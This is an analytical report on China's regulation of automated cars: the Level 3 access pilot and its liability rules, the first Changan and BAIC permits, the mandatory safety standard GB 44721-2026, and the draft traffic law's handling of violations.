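Remote supervision is also weakest when many cars fail at once. One officer can look after three cars if they fail at different times. If a fleet of a hundred cars stops together, an operator at Shanghai's minimum ratio has 34 officers, and nearly all of them have three stranded cars to handle. The operator also has only 15 minutes to send staff to every car that can't be restarted. If the fault is in the network, the officers may not be able to connect to the cars. Shanghai requires a backup control link for this reason, but the ratio of officers to cars doesn't measure whether a company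 can handle a fault that stops many cars at once.

It is also unclear whether such an event would trigger an automatic suspension under Shanghai's rules. If nobody is hurt and no airbag opens, the only possible ground is "major social impact", and someone has to decide whether blocked roads qualify. The consultation draft referred only to "social impact", so the threshold in the final rules is higher.

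Public records don't settle whether authorities paused new permits after Wuhan, and the ministry's totals are only weak evidence. *工信部：全国累计发放智能网联汽车测试示范牌照超2万张* (陈, 2026) reports that Guo had already given the same figures for permits, roads and distance on 27 July, and they hadn't changed by late October. A pause could explain this, but so could the reuse of old figures or ordinary growth hidden by rounding. At the average pace since 2018, three months of testing would add only about 7 million km, too little to turn "over 220 million" into "over 230 million".

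Local governments continued to make rules in the meantime. The register lists new rules for driverless trials in Pingshan in May, Jiangmen in September and Shanghai in October, and it lists no national suspension among the significant changes since May. In October, Jining, in Shandong province, removed a clause that had contemplated trials of some special-purpose driverless vehicles without normal plates, but this wasn't a general ban. The new rules show that driverless testing was still formally possible, but not how many applications officials approved. A ministry could also ask cities to hold back permits without publishing an order.

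### Crash reports the public doesn't see

Critics say that crash information about automated cars is suppressed in China. This could mean that companies hide crashes from regulators, or that regulators and companies hide them from the public.

The local rules make it difficult and risky to hide a crash from a regulator, though a company could still misdescribe the cause. Xiamen's draft requires monthly crash reports, and a report within 24 hours if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company that misses that deadline can lose its right to test for 24 months. In Shanghai, test cars send data continuously to a city platform, and the company must stop testing if the connection breaks. The Shanghai draft also lists deliberately concealing a crash as a ground for ending a trial.

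Companies send these reports to the joint working groups, and neither the Xiamen nor the Shanghai draft requires anyone to publish them. As a result, the state may have a fairly complete record of crashes while the public knows only about those that bystanders filmed or reporters covered. The Chongqing and Wuhan failures did become public, but outsiders can't calculate an incident rate from a few known cases because they don't know how many others there were.

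The charge is convincing as a complaint about what officials publish. To show that officials actively suppress crash news, critics would need other evidence, such as deleted reports or instructions to journalists. Either way, the published totals can't be used to test the assumption that there were no deaths.

Li Bin, founder of the electric carmaker Nio, told 经济参考报 that insurers and other third parties should provide real data on accident rates so that users can see whether automated driving is safer than human driving. Insurers could begin with the test fleets, since cities such as Xiamen already require accident insurance or a compensation guarantee for every test car.

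## The pilot that put the first Level 3 cars on the road

Until December 2025, no company in China could take a Level 3 car beyond trials. Some had announced "L3 licences", but these were only testing permits, according to an official at the Beijing carmaker BAIC cited in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025). To go beyond testing, companies had to join a pilot that the industry, police, housing and transport ministries announced on 17 November 2023.

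### From application to permit

The pilot is open to Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries that are ready for mass production. A carmaker must apply with a "user", the company that will run the vehicles, and the two must sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. In theory the user could be a robotaxi company, a ride-hailing platform or a developer of automated driving systems, according to 段 and colleagues.

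The government of the city where the vehicles will run must also approve and stamp the application. Applicants state the system's operating conditions, the planned start of production and the number of vehicles on the form. The provincial industry authority reviews the application with the police, transport and other departments, and recommends it to the ministry. The first deadline was 20 December 2023, about a month after the notice, but provinces could submit more applications later.

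In June 2024 the four ministries, with the help of experts, selected nine groups from the applicants. The groups' carmakers included BYD and Nio. Wallstreetcn's *MIIT* (2024) points out that this completed only the first of the pilot's five stages. None of the nine could yet sell a Level 3 model or put one on the road.

Each selected carmaker then wrote a plan for testing its model and assessing its safety, and the industry and police ministries had to confirm the plan. The guide annexed to the notice requires simulation, track tests and, once the car has passed on the track, tests on public roads. The company may not change the automated system's hardware or software during the tests. It must also show how it looked during design for hazards caused by faults, such as a sensor that stops working, and by shortcomings, such as a working sensor that can't make out a pedestrian in low sun. Local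 authorities supervise the tests, and a technical body working for the industry ministry evaluates the results.

Only a carmaker that passes may apply for product access. The ministry reviews the application, publishes its intention and decides. If it grants access, it must announce how long the permit lasts and where it applies. 段 and colleagues noted in 2023 that the rules left open what would happen when a permit expired.

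The first permits came almost 25 months after the notice, and only two of the nine carmakers received one. In 2020, eleven ministries and agencies had set a goal of producing Level 3 cars at scale by 2025.

### Insurance, monitoring and responsibility

Private buyers can't take part in the pilot, because the guide requires the user to be a company with its own legal personality and fixed premises in the city. Nobody else may use the cars, and a company that breaks this rule loses its place in the pilot. Once the police register a car, the company may not transfer or mortgage it until the pilot ends.

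The user company must buy compulsory traffic insurance and at least 5 million yuan of accident liability cover for each car. It must also put a trained safety operator in the driver's seat. The operator must have three years' driving experience, no record of drink-driving, and an employment or service contract with the company.

The guide gives the operator stricter duties than the definition of Level 3 would suggest. Even while the system is driving, the operator must monitor the car and its surroundings, and must intervene if the system asks or if the situation looks unsuitable for the system. An operator who read messages in the motorway queue would break this rule. *China Grants Road Access to First Batch of L3 Automated Driving Vehicles* (Luo, 2025) says that brief phone use may be permitted at Level 3, which is a fair description of the level in general but doesn't fit the guide. In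 practice, the operator of a pilot car has much the same duty to watch the road as a Level 2 driver.

If the operator still does not respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The guide was already stricter on this point in 2023 than the 2020 draft of the taxonomy.

A second group of employees watches the cars remotely. They must warn the operator if the system fails or the car leaves its permitted area, and call the police if the operator can't or won't act. The carmaker and the user company send safety data to a local government platform and to national systems. The carmaker also writes monthly and annual reports on whether the product still meets the technical requirements. The authorities can use this material to reassess and adjust the permit.

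Responsibility for a crash depends first on whether the automated function was active. If it was off, the ordinary rules apply. If it was on, the insurers pay up to their limits, and Article 76 of the existing traffic law determines how the parties share the rest. The user company pays the automated car's share and can then try to recover the money from the carmaker, the system's developer, an equipment supplier or the operator, if one of them was at fault.

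Suppose a pilot car hits a motorcyclist in a traffic queue while the system is driving. The motorcyclist can claim from the insurers and the user company without finding out whether the software, a sensor or the operator was to blame. Luo writes that liability shifts to the carmaker once a Level 3 system is active, but under the guide the carmaker pays only at the second step and if it was at fault.

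The guide has no separate rule for the handover. If the operator grabs the wheel two seconds before the collision, the function is off at the moment of impact, which seems to bring the crash under the ordinary rules. This probably makes little difference to the motorcyclist, because a Chinese employer generally must pay for harm that its staff cause in the course of their work. A private owner who grabbed the wheel two seconds before a crash would have no employer to pay for the harm.

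The handover also shows a gap in the evidence rules. Within two hours of a crash, the two companies must upload video that runs from at least 15 seconds before it to at least five seconds after it. But the guide lets them end the clip when the system switches off, if that happened earlier. Read literally, this would let them leave out the last two seconds before the motorcyclist was hit. The police can demand more material, and a company that fails to provide the required information without good reason is held responsible for the accident.

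The guide treats traffic violations differently from damage. The police penalise the operator under the ordinary rules, unless they can establish that the system caused the violation.

### Suspension and exit

The city police can report a car to the city's pilot authorities if, since its registration, the automated system has caused any of the following:

- three traffic violations worth at least three penalty points each
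- two crashes for which the car's side bore at least equal responsibility
- a violation or crash with a large social impact

They can also report a car that they consider seriously unsafe. If the city then finds a safety problem, the companies must stop using that version of the system in every car of the same model. They can resume only after the carmaker reports its corrections to the industry and police ministries and an assessment confirms that the problem is gone.

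The numerical thresholds appear to apply to each car separately, although all the cars may run the same software. In a fleet of 46, every car could commit two such violations, 92 in total, without reaching the threshold. The police would then have to rely on their general power to report unsafe cars. Counting violations across the fleet would make more sense, since a suspension applies to the shared software.

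The pilot ends for the companies concerned if, for example, the system has a safety problem that the carmaker can't fix. It also ends if the system causes a crash that kills someone or seriously injures at least three people, and the automated car's side is mainly or fully responsible. The carmaker must then switch off the automated function, and the user company must change or cancel the cars' registration.

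### The permits of 15 December 2025

The industry ministry approved one model from Changan, a state-owned carmaker in Chongqing, and one from BAIC. *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* (Ma, 2025) reports that the ministry described both approvals as conditional. *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment* (Monika, 2025) gives a fuller list of the roads covered.

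| | Changan Deepal SL03 | BAIC Arcfox Alpha S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved model | SC7000AAARBEV | BJ7001A61NBEV |
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Maximum speed in automated mode | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Type of driving | Single lane, in congestion | Single lane |
| Type of road | Motorways and urban expressways | Motorways and urban expressways |
| Permitted roads | Sections including the Inner Ring Expressway, the New Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue | Sections including the Beijing–Taipei Expressway, the Airport North Line Expressway and the Daxing Airport Expressway |

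Wu says that both cars may drive themselves only in congestion, but Ma and Monika apply that condition only to the Changan. The Arcfox's higher speed limit makes more sense if that car may also drive itself in moving traffic.

Chongqing's police issued the first plate, 渝AD0001Z, on 20 December. The car's user company is Changan Cheliang Technology, according to *Changan Auto Gets China's First L3 Self-Driving EV License Plate* (Ge, 2025). Because it is a Changan subsidiary, it is unlikely to sue the carmaker over a defect, so the guide's right of recovery may have little effect here. That right would matter more if the user were an independent taxi company.

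Beijing followed on 23 December with plates for three Arcfox cars. The car's system disables the automated function outside the approved road sections, according to The Beijing News' *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). Caixin's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025) reports that 46 Changan cars began pilot operations in Chongqing on 26 December, which brings the known total in the two cities to 49.

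These cars can use few roads. Chongqing's 2024 notice opened about 125 km to the pilot, made up of 36.57 km of ordinary city roads and 88.94 km of urban expressways. That is a tiny fraction of the roads open to testing nationwide.

The public can't buy the cars but may be able to ride in them. A Chongqing newspaper reported in August 2026 that residents could now hail approved automated cars through a ride platform. The article mentioned the service alongside Changan's Level 3 plate, but didn't make clear whether the cars on the platform were the Deepals.

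### Results so far

The carmakers' published performance figures predate the pilot. Changan said it had tested its system for more than 5 million km in Chongqing, across 191 driving scenarios, without an accident or a traffic violation, according to TechNode's *Changan Automobile wins China's first license plate for Level 3 autonomous driving* (2025). Changan classed 36% of the conditions as extreme. BAIC claimed more than 800,000 km of "equivalent" testing, in an account reposted on Sina. "Equivalent" suggests that some of this distance was simulated or converted from other tests, so the two totals aren't comparable.

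Neither the ministry nor the carmakers appear to have published the distance driven in the pilot, the number of takeover requests or any crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the first year went well. The guide doesn't require anyone to release the monthly reports, just as nobody has to release crash reports from local testing. No suspension has been reported, which is mildly encouraging.

### Conditional access compared with other permissions

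Conditional access is product access limited to named roads, speeds and users, with continuous monitoring. Unlike a testing permit, it means the ministry has judged the model fit for production, so the police can give each car a formal plate. Huanqiu says the pilot cars differ from the driverless cars on trial in Beijing and Wuhan in stage, not technology.

A testing permit can allow more demanding driving than an approval for sale does. Monika reports that Hyptec, a brand of the carmaker GAC, had permission to test a Level 3 system on motorways at up to 120 km/h, well above the limit for either approved car. The permit didn't approve Hyptec's model for sale.

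Ordinary product access is much broader. The carmaker can sell the model to anyone, the buyer can drive it on any public road open to cars, and nobody from a user company has to sit in each car or watch it remotely. 通信世界, a telecoms trade publication, calls conditional access only a starting point, because the permission stays tied to monitoring, incident response and later assessment.

The limits on speed and roads reduce how much harm a mistake can do. At 50 km/h a car has less than a fifth of its kinetic energy at 116 km/h, the speed of the Xiaomi car before the Tongling crash. Low speed also makes a handover easier. If a person needs ten seconds to regain full control, the car travels about 140 metres at 50 km/h and about 220 metres at 80 km/h before they do. Keeping to one lane removes the risks of changing lanes, although the system still has to cope with other drivers cutting in.

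Because the cars are restricted to one user company, the authorities always know who must pay, who employs the operator and who can take a car off the road. If private owners were allowed, the ministry would have to deal with those who skip training, ignore requests to update software or sell the car to a buyer who hasn't read the manual.

The ministry can then widen or withdraw the permit based on monitoring. A Changan official told Wu that the company would extend the system's scope through over-the-air updates as policy evolved. But the guide requires the ministry to approve any update to the automated driving function, and the user company may also refuse the update.

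### Whether the pilot is too narrow

A fleet this small can't produce much evidence about rare accidents. If each of Changan's 46 cars drove itself for two hours a day at an average of 25 km/h, the fleet would cover about 840,000 km in a year, a sixth of the distance Changan says it had already driven in testing. Even if no one died over that distance, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate would be about 360 per 100 million km.

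The operators are trained employees who have to keep watching the road, so the pilot can show how often the system requests help, but not how quickly an ordinary owner would put down a phone and respond. This is a bigger limitation than the number of cars, because adding more under the same rules would improve the statistics without measuring owners' response times.

Officials say that starting small is safer and lets regulators learn. Sun Hang, chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Xinhua that the permits deliberately cover typical, low-risk stretches of road. Qu Guochun, who heads the industry ministry's equipment centre, said the pilot would also test whether the regulatory system could be enforced and extended. Police have to register the cars and investigate crashes, insurers have to price the cover, and the data have to reach several government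 platforms in a usable form. Forty-nine cars are enough to reveal many problems with these procedures, and they pose much less danger than a large fleet would if something goes wrong.

This is a good argument for the first few months, but a weaker one for keeping the same conditions for long, because the pilot will soon have tested the procedures but not how ordinary users behave. The ministry could study that behaviour before opening sales to the public, for example by letting some operators look away on the slowest roads while remote staff keep watching. It could also publish the monthly figures it already receives.

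The ministries also wanted experience from the pilot to support new laws and technical standards, according to a consultation draft of the notice. A draft of the mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 appeared only about two months after the first plates were issued, so any influence the pilot had on the standard probably came more from the tests and assessments before December 2025 than from driving under the permits.

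### The second batch

According to Cui, Guo Shougang of the industry ministry said in September 2026 that the pilot would steadily extend to motorway navigation, automated parking and goods delivery. On 22 October he said a second batch of access pilots was under way, 经济参考报 reported, but he did not name the carmakers or give a date for their permits.

The ministry seems to have issued no permits for this batch by late October, and the Changan and BAIC models still appear to be the only two with conditional access as of early December 2026. Fu Bingfeng of the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers told Wu that the ministry would issue permits as products matured, so there may be no fixed date. Motorway navigation would change the most for people in the cars, since it would end the single-lane limit and usually mean speeds well above 80 km/h.

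## The mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems

In the 2023 pilot, each carmaker wrote its own plan for testing a model, and the ministries judged the models one at a time. From 1 July 2027, new Level 3 and Level 4 models will also have to meet a common minimum set by the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, which the market regulator and the Standardization Administration approved on 30 July 2026. The industry ministry's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) explains what the standard requires and how the authorities will check compliance.

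The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking systems, for which the ministry published a separate draft in October 2026. A car that can drive itself on the motorway and park itself may therefore have to meet two standards.

Makers may choose their own sensors under the standard, as Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association confirmed in Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026). Each maker therefore has to show the authorities why its particular design is safe. 差评's *开车可以不系安全带了？自动驾驶国标到底说了啥？* (2026), a walk-through of the June draft, recalls rumours that the standard would require lidar, a laser sensor, and rule out cars that rely on cameras alone.

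### From a voluntary standard to a binding one

The new standard replaces GB/T 44721-2024, which was voluntary. In April 2026, Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) noted that China still had no mandatory national safety regulation for automated vehicles.

Much of the binding rule's content was already in the 2024 standard. IGARR's *China* (2026) compares that standard with an early 2026 draft of the rule. The 2024 standard had annexes on the maker's safety assurance, its safety documents and confirmatory tests. The draft added chapters on how an assessor verifies the assurance and the documents, and annexes for Level 3 systems on expressways and for Level 4 systems.

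The ministry moved quickly on the standard. Drafting began in 2025, a first draft came out in February 2026, and the draft for approval was open for comment for only eight days in June. According to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026), the June draft required new models to comply at once and gave already approved models 13 months. If the final text keeps that period, the Changan and BAIC models have until 1 August 2028 to comply.

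The standard gives the ministry a common basis for approving models, which it will need if it wants to approve more than a few. But a model that meets the standard still needs product access, each car still needs registration, and the standard does not open the pilot to private buyers. Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the parts maker Valeo's China business, therefore overstated its effect when he told Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, that it removes policy barriers to mass production and legal road use.

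### The attentive driver as a benchmark

The standard requires an automated system to drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human driver. The system must not create unreasonable safety risks for its users or other people on the road.

An attentive driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one, because national crash figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A system that matched those figures could still fall short of an attentive driver.

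Suppose an electric bicycle pulls out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 28 metres. A driver who takes two seconds to react hits the bicycle at about 46 km/h. The system has to avoid this crash because an attentive driver would. If the bicycle pulls out 15 metres ahead, neither driver can stop in time, so the benchmark doesn't require the system to, though it should still brake. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told Xinhua that the test scenarios include electric bicycles because the drafters wanted to reflect Chinese traffic.

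The benchmark is harder to apply to a whole year of driving. A system never gets tired, but it may misread a hand signal that any human would understand. If it prevents ten ordinary crashes and causes one that no attentive person would have caused, it is safer than that person on a simple count of crashes. An assessor could still reject it under the rule against unreasonable risk. The standard also sets requirements for particular driving situations, so a good average shouldn't excuse dangerous performance in one of them.

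The standard sets a minimum. In September 2026, nine central agencies issued a plan for the industry up to 2030 that aims for automated cars substantially safer than human drivers, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register.

### Keeping the user ready

A Level 3 car has to check that its user can take over. Sun told Xinhua that the system must monitor whether the person is in the driver's seat and wearing a seat belt. At least once every 30 seconds, it must also assess whether they are fit to take over, using at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head.

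These checks would have caught Wang, the drunk man in Zhejiang who slept in the passenger seat. They would be less useful for detecting someone who is awake but slow to react, because open eyes don't show how quickly a person can understand a traffic situation.

A lowered head is an ambiguous sign of incapacity, since people also lower their heads to read messages, which a Level 3 user is allowed to do. If a car treated every lowered head as a sign of incapacity, its user would have to keep their head up like a Level 2 driver. Requiring two indicators probably helps, because a car could combine head position with eye closure to distinguish someone reading from someone asleep.

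The standard also requires the system to switch on and off safely and to show clearly whether it is ready, active or disengaging. The maker has to tell users the car's automation level, what the system can and can't do, and when their own role changes. It can do this on its website and the car's screen as well as in the manual. For people outside the car, a separate October 2026 draft on vehicle lighting proposes blue-green lamps on cars with Level 3 or higher systems.

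### When nobody takes over

If the user of a Level 3 car falls asleep on a motorway at 80 km/h just after a monitoring cycle has ended, the system may need up to 30 seconds to detect it, and the car covers 667 metres in that time. The system then issues a takeover request. If it waits ten seconds for a response, the car covers another 222 metres. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared adds 123 metres. In total, the car travels about a kilometre after the user falls asleep, or 1.6 km if it starts at 120 km/h. The system has to drive safely over that whole distance without a human to correct it.

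According to Sun, a Level 3 system's minimal-risk manoeuvre should bring the car to a safe stop at the side of the road, clear of traffic. The 2020 draft of the taxonomy had accepted a stop in the lane.

This may be difficult for the two models in the pilot, which have approval to drive themselves only within a single lane. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has to cross at least one other lane to reach the side. These models may need a substantial update before any grace period ends, unless their makers have already built in an emergency lane change.

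The manoeuvre is harder still when a fault has triggered it. If a side-facing sensor has failed, the car may be unable to detect whether the next lane is free, and stopping where it is could be safer. Stopping in place could also be safer in a tunnel with no hard shoulder. Sun described the roadside as the goal of the manoeuvre, which suggests that a system may stop elsewhere when it can't get there safely.

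The ten-second figure in this example comes from Ji Xuehong, an academic at North China University of Technology, who told Economic Information Daily that under the standard the driver is responsible if they haven't taken over within ten seconds of the request. The ministry's explanation contains no such rule. Ten seconds may well be a sensible time to wait before beginning the manoeuvre, but a technical standard can't determine who pays for a crash, and a user who is asleep still won't be driving when the time runs out.

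### Whether Level 3 still differs from Level 4

A Level 3 car must now be able to reach a safe state alone, which used to be the mark of Level 4. The levels still differ in what the designer may assume about the human, as Sun's account and 差评's reading of the June draft show:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the car | Must respond to takeover requests | Not needed within the operating conditions |
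| Monitoring of the user's fitness to take over | Required | Not required |
| Aim of the minimal-risk manoeuvre | Stop at the side of the road, clear of traffic | Stop in a safe area, clear of traffic |
| Driving skills in the June draft | For city streets, at least lane driving, lane changes and junctions | Also lane changes around obstacles, U-turns and reversing |

Sun called the Level 4 aim more demanding. A hard shoulder is outside the traffic lanes but still dangerous to wait on, and the passengers of a driverless car can't drive it away. A lay-by or car park would be better.

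The larger difference is how often a system has to rely on the manoeuvre. Suppose a car reaches the edge of its operating conditions once per trip, its user ignores one takeover request in 1,000, and the manoeuvre fails once in 10,000 attempts. A Level 3 car would then have one failed manoeuvre every 10 million trips. A Level 4 car with the same equipment would have one every 10,000 trips if it had to stop by itself each time. To match the Level 3 car, it would need a manoeuvre that is 1,000 times more reliable, or operating conditions so wide that it rarely reaches their edge.

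These figures are invented, and they understate the risk of Level 3. They leave out crashes in which the user takes over but does so badly. They also assume that ignored requests and failed manoeuvres are unrelated, when both may be more common late at night. Still, they show why a maker could meet the Level 3 requirements with a system that would be unacceptable at Level 4. At Level 3 the user is still the usual fallback, and the system's own manoeuvre is now there for when the user ignores a request.

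Remote assistance complicates the distinction. The final text also covers it, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). A robotaxi that gets advice from a remote employee on how to pass a blocked junction can still be Level 4, because the system keeps driving. But if it needs that employee's help to reach a safe state, it doesn't meet the taxonomy's definition of Level 4. A fair test is to cut the connection and see whether the car can still stop safely.

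### How assessors examine a model

Assessment has three parts, which the ministry's explanation presents as a single system.

Assessors start with the maker's safety management. The standard requires a safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and continuous improvement, from design through production and after sale. According to Xiao and Ge, this includes online updates, accident response and supply chain risks. If a supplier changes a camera's software, for example, someone at the carmaker should find out, work out how the change affects the automated system and have the power to stop the release. The maker must also be able to run its own simulations, track tests and road tests during development.

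**The safety case.** A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. The Chinese term, 安全档案, literally means "safety file". The manufacturer must describe the system's functions, architecture and operation, identify the risks, and explain how it has reduced them. A 17-page annex sets out how to compile the safety case.

A maker might claim that if the user is asleep and nobody responds, the car will reach the roadside safely. The maker would need separate evidence that the monitor detects sleep, that the car detects traffic in the next lane, and that the brakes and steering still work after a single fault. If the maker tested the lane change only in daylight, a reviewer should ask for tests at night or for a limit on when the system may operate.

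A third-party testing body then runs confirmatory tests on the system itself, using three recommended standards that cover simulation, track tests and road tests. Makers can't avoid these standards in practice, because the testing body uses them to check compliance with the mandatory standard.

Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the others. In a simulation, testers can have the electric bicycle pull out thousands of times at slightly different speeds and angles, but the results depend on how well the software models real sensors and brakes. On a track, they can check a few of those cases with a real car. *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the track standard specifies the procedure and the conditions for a pass. Public roads add unscripted situations, though a dangerous one may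 not occur during the test.

The June draft also had criteria for deciding whether vehicles belong to the same type, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). These criteria matter because a maker may want one assessment to cover several versions of a car, and versions that look identical can drive differently if their software differs.

The duties continue once the cars are on the road. Xiao and Ge report that regulators may periodically review the company's safety management. Separate mandatory standards cover software updates, cybersecurity and the driving data recorder. The ministry says it is also working on standards for exchanging and managing data on safety incidents.

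### What a reviewer can miss

A carmaker writes its own safety case, so it decides which hazards to discuss and produces most of the evidence. It also knows the system far better than any official. A weak reviewer may approve a long, tidy file that leaves out the most important hazard.

The standard partly addresses this problem. The annex makes it harder to omit whole subjects from the file, and assessors must judge whether the file is robust as well as complete. Auditing the company helps show whether the people who wrote the file follow the procedures they describe. The confirmatory tests don't depend on the maker's evidence, so a car that fails to stop on the track can't pass, however good its file is.

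Tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a system mishandles 5% of the situations it could meet, and the testers choose 30 at random, it has a 21% chance of passing them all. If it mishandles 1%, the chance is 74%. In practice, the scenarios aren't chosen at random. The ministry says China has built a unified set of standard test scenarios, which treats makers equally and makes results comparable. But makers can also tune their systems to scenarios they know in advance. Adding some unannounced scenarios, based on the weakest claims in each safety case, would help.

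To catch a fleet-wide failure like the one in Wuhan, a reviewer has to ask what happens when a shared server or network goes down and check whether the safety case covers that outage.

Newer "end-to-end" systems are harder to review because one large neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions, with no separate modules for seeing and planning that a reviewer could examine. The maker can describe the network's structure and still be unable to explain why the car braked in a particular case. The *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register lists six drafts of non-binding guidance on AI in vehicles from November 2026, including one on testing end-to-end systems.

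The review of the company and its safety case may also lack independence, because the ministry's explanation specifies a third party for the confirmatory tests but not for this review. It doesn't provide for publishing safety cases either, so outside engineers may be unable to look for what a reviewer missed. Other authorities can still step in later. In August 2026, four agencies began a year-long enforcement campaign that includes checks on whether makers have adequately tested their automated functions. Under Article 101 of the draft traffic law, the police ministry and other departments would assess the road safety risks of these functions, and the authorities could order a maker to suspend a risky system.

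The arrangement should generally work well against careless companies and obvious defects. The main protection against hazards that neither the maker nor the reviewer has thought of is still to start with few cars, at low speeds, and monitor them.

### The separate test of traffic rules

Article 96 of the draft traffic law would also require an automated car to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules at a qualified institution when a company applies for product access or permission to import it. Article 103 gives the police ministry the lead in writing the detailed measures, so police requirements would apply before a model goes on sale as well as when each car is registered.

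The test's content would come from a planned mandatory standard, *智能网联汽车 道路通行规定符合性测试内容和方法*, which went out for consultation on 3 September 2026. The *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register infers the link between the two from their subject and timing.

A separate test makes sense because safe driving and lawful driving are not the same. Rolling slowly over a stop line at an empty junction breaks the rules but may endanger nobody, while driving at the speed limit in thick fog may be dangerous even if it breaks no numerical limit.

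Following traffic rules can also conflict with driving as an attentive human would. Suppose a van has broken down on a two-way street with a solid centre line. An attentive human might check for oncoming traffic and drive round it. An automated car that does the same may commit a violation, but if it waits behind the van, it blocks the street. Testers will have to decide which behaviour passes. If they accept only strict obedience, makers will probably build cars that get stuck and call for remote help more often.

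Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a car will stay lawful, because traffic rules change, cities add their own, and a software update can alter how the car behaves at a junction. The draft law would hold the maker responsible for violations while the system is driving, which would give the maker a reason to keep the car lawful after the test.

The proposed test standard was still a draft in late November 2026 and would take effect 12 months after publication. On that schedule, it can't apply before the last weeks of 2027, at least four months after the safety standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect. Models approved in between would have to meet the safety standard but not the test standard. If the draft traffic law came into force during that time, companies would need to pass a test whose mandatory methods did not yet apply, unless the authorities made interim arrangements.

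## Who answers for traffic violations

A car that has passed a test of the traffic rules can still run a red light. The police can fine a human driver and put points on their licence, but while a Level 3 system is driving, the person in the seat may legitimately be reading messages. For violations that happen then, Article 97 of the draft traffic law would have the police deal with the car's manufacturer or importer instead.

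This would reverse the default in the 2023 pilot, where the police penalise the safety operator unless they can establish that the system caused the violation.

### What Article 97 requires

If a violation occurs while the automated function is active, the manufacturer or importer must 接受处理, literally "accept handling". Article 120 of the draft uses the same phrase for ordinary tickets, giving a car's owner 30 days to "accept handling" after a traffic camera records a violation. In practice this means dealing with the police over the case, which includes contesting the allegation and paying any fine. The phrase doesn't imply that the recipient committed the violation, since an owner can get a notice when someone else was driving.

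A company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with the automated function has to prove it. If the Level 3 car in the motorway queue drifts across a solid line while the system is steering, the company can't show that the function was unrelated. The police don't have to find out whether a camera, the map or the software was to blame.

In other cases the company could prove this quite easily, because the violation involves something an automated function doesn't control. A passenger in the back might not be wearing a seat belt or might throw litter out of the window, or the owner might have covered part of the number plate.

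Responsibility is harder to assign when a violation has more than one cause. If worn tyres lengthen the car's stopping distance and it crosses a stop line, the tyres contributed, but so did the system by braking too late for the available grip. "Unrelated" is a demanding standard, and on a plain reading the maker would still have to answer for the violation.

It makes sense to put this burden on the maker, which has the records and understands the software. But Article 97 doesn't specify who must prove that the function was active. A camera photographs the number plate, which identifies the owner. Under Article 120, the police notify the owner within five days of entering the violation in their system, and an owner who lent the car to someone must pass the notice on. The draft has no equivalent step for a car that was driving itself.

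If owners had to prove that the function was on, they would need data from the maker, and the maker would avoid the ticket if the data showed it was off. Article 100 offers a better solution by requiring makers to give the police the data they need to deal with violations. The police could then check whether the function was on before they notify anyone. The outcome of disputes about the seconds around a handover will depend on what the car recorded.

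### Violations and accidents

Article 97 covers breaches of traffic rules, but some press reports extended it to accidents. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reported that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible if an accident happened while the function was active. Sixth Tone reported Zheng Fei's view that the draft was the country's first attempt to address responsibility in accidents involving automated cars, but also his warning that it did not fully cover civil compensation. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) and the regulatory news service MLex, in *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026), wrote only of violations.

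Article 97 determines who answers to the police for a traffic violation, even if the violation causes no accident. It doesn't apply if a car that is obeying every rule hits a child who runs out in front of it. If a car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, Article 97 determines who answers for running the light, but other rules determine who compensates the cyclist. Article 98 lets the police obtain the car's data and commission expert tests for the investigation, and it requires the maker to cooperate.

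A traffic violation is often good evidence of who caused a crash, but responsibility for the violation doesn't determine how much of the resulting loss each party should pay. A manufacturer could be held responsible for running a red light and still dispute how much of an injured cyclist's loss it should cover.

In Yicai's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026), two legal scholars at China University of Political Science and Law also read the draft narrowly. Zheng Fei said the draft mainly settles how violations are handled administratively, and that later rules would have to divide civil, product and criminal liability. Zhang Li, deputy dean of the law school, thinks it may be too early for the traffic law to regulate civil liability. To do so, legislators would have to add manufacturers, service operators and system developers to the parties who can be liable.

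### What later measures must settle

Article 103 leaves the detailed handling of violations to measures that the police ministry will write with other departments. Zheng Fei calls this framework legislation and expects the State Council's implementing regulation for the traffic law to supply details.

The largest gap is that the draft sets no fine amount for a manufacturer. The penalties listed in Article 127 are warnings, fines, confiscation, suspension or loss of a driving licence, and detention. A company has no driving licence to lose, and the police can't detain it, so a fine is the most obvious penalty. But the ordinary fine in Article 130, 50 to 200 yuan or up to 500 yuan in serious cases, applies to drivers and to the owners and managers of vehicles.

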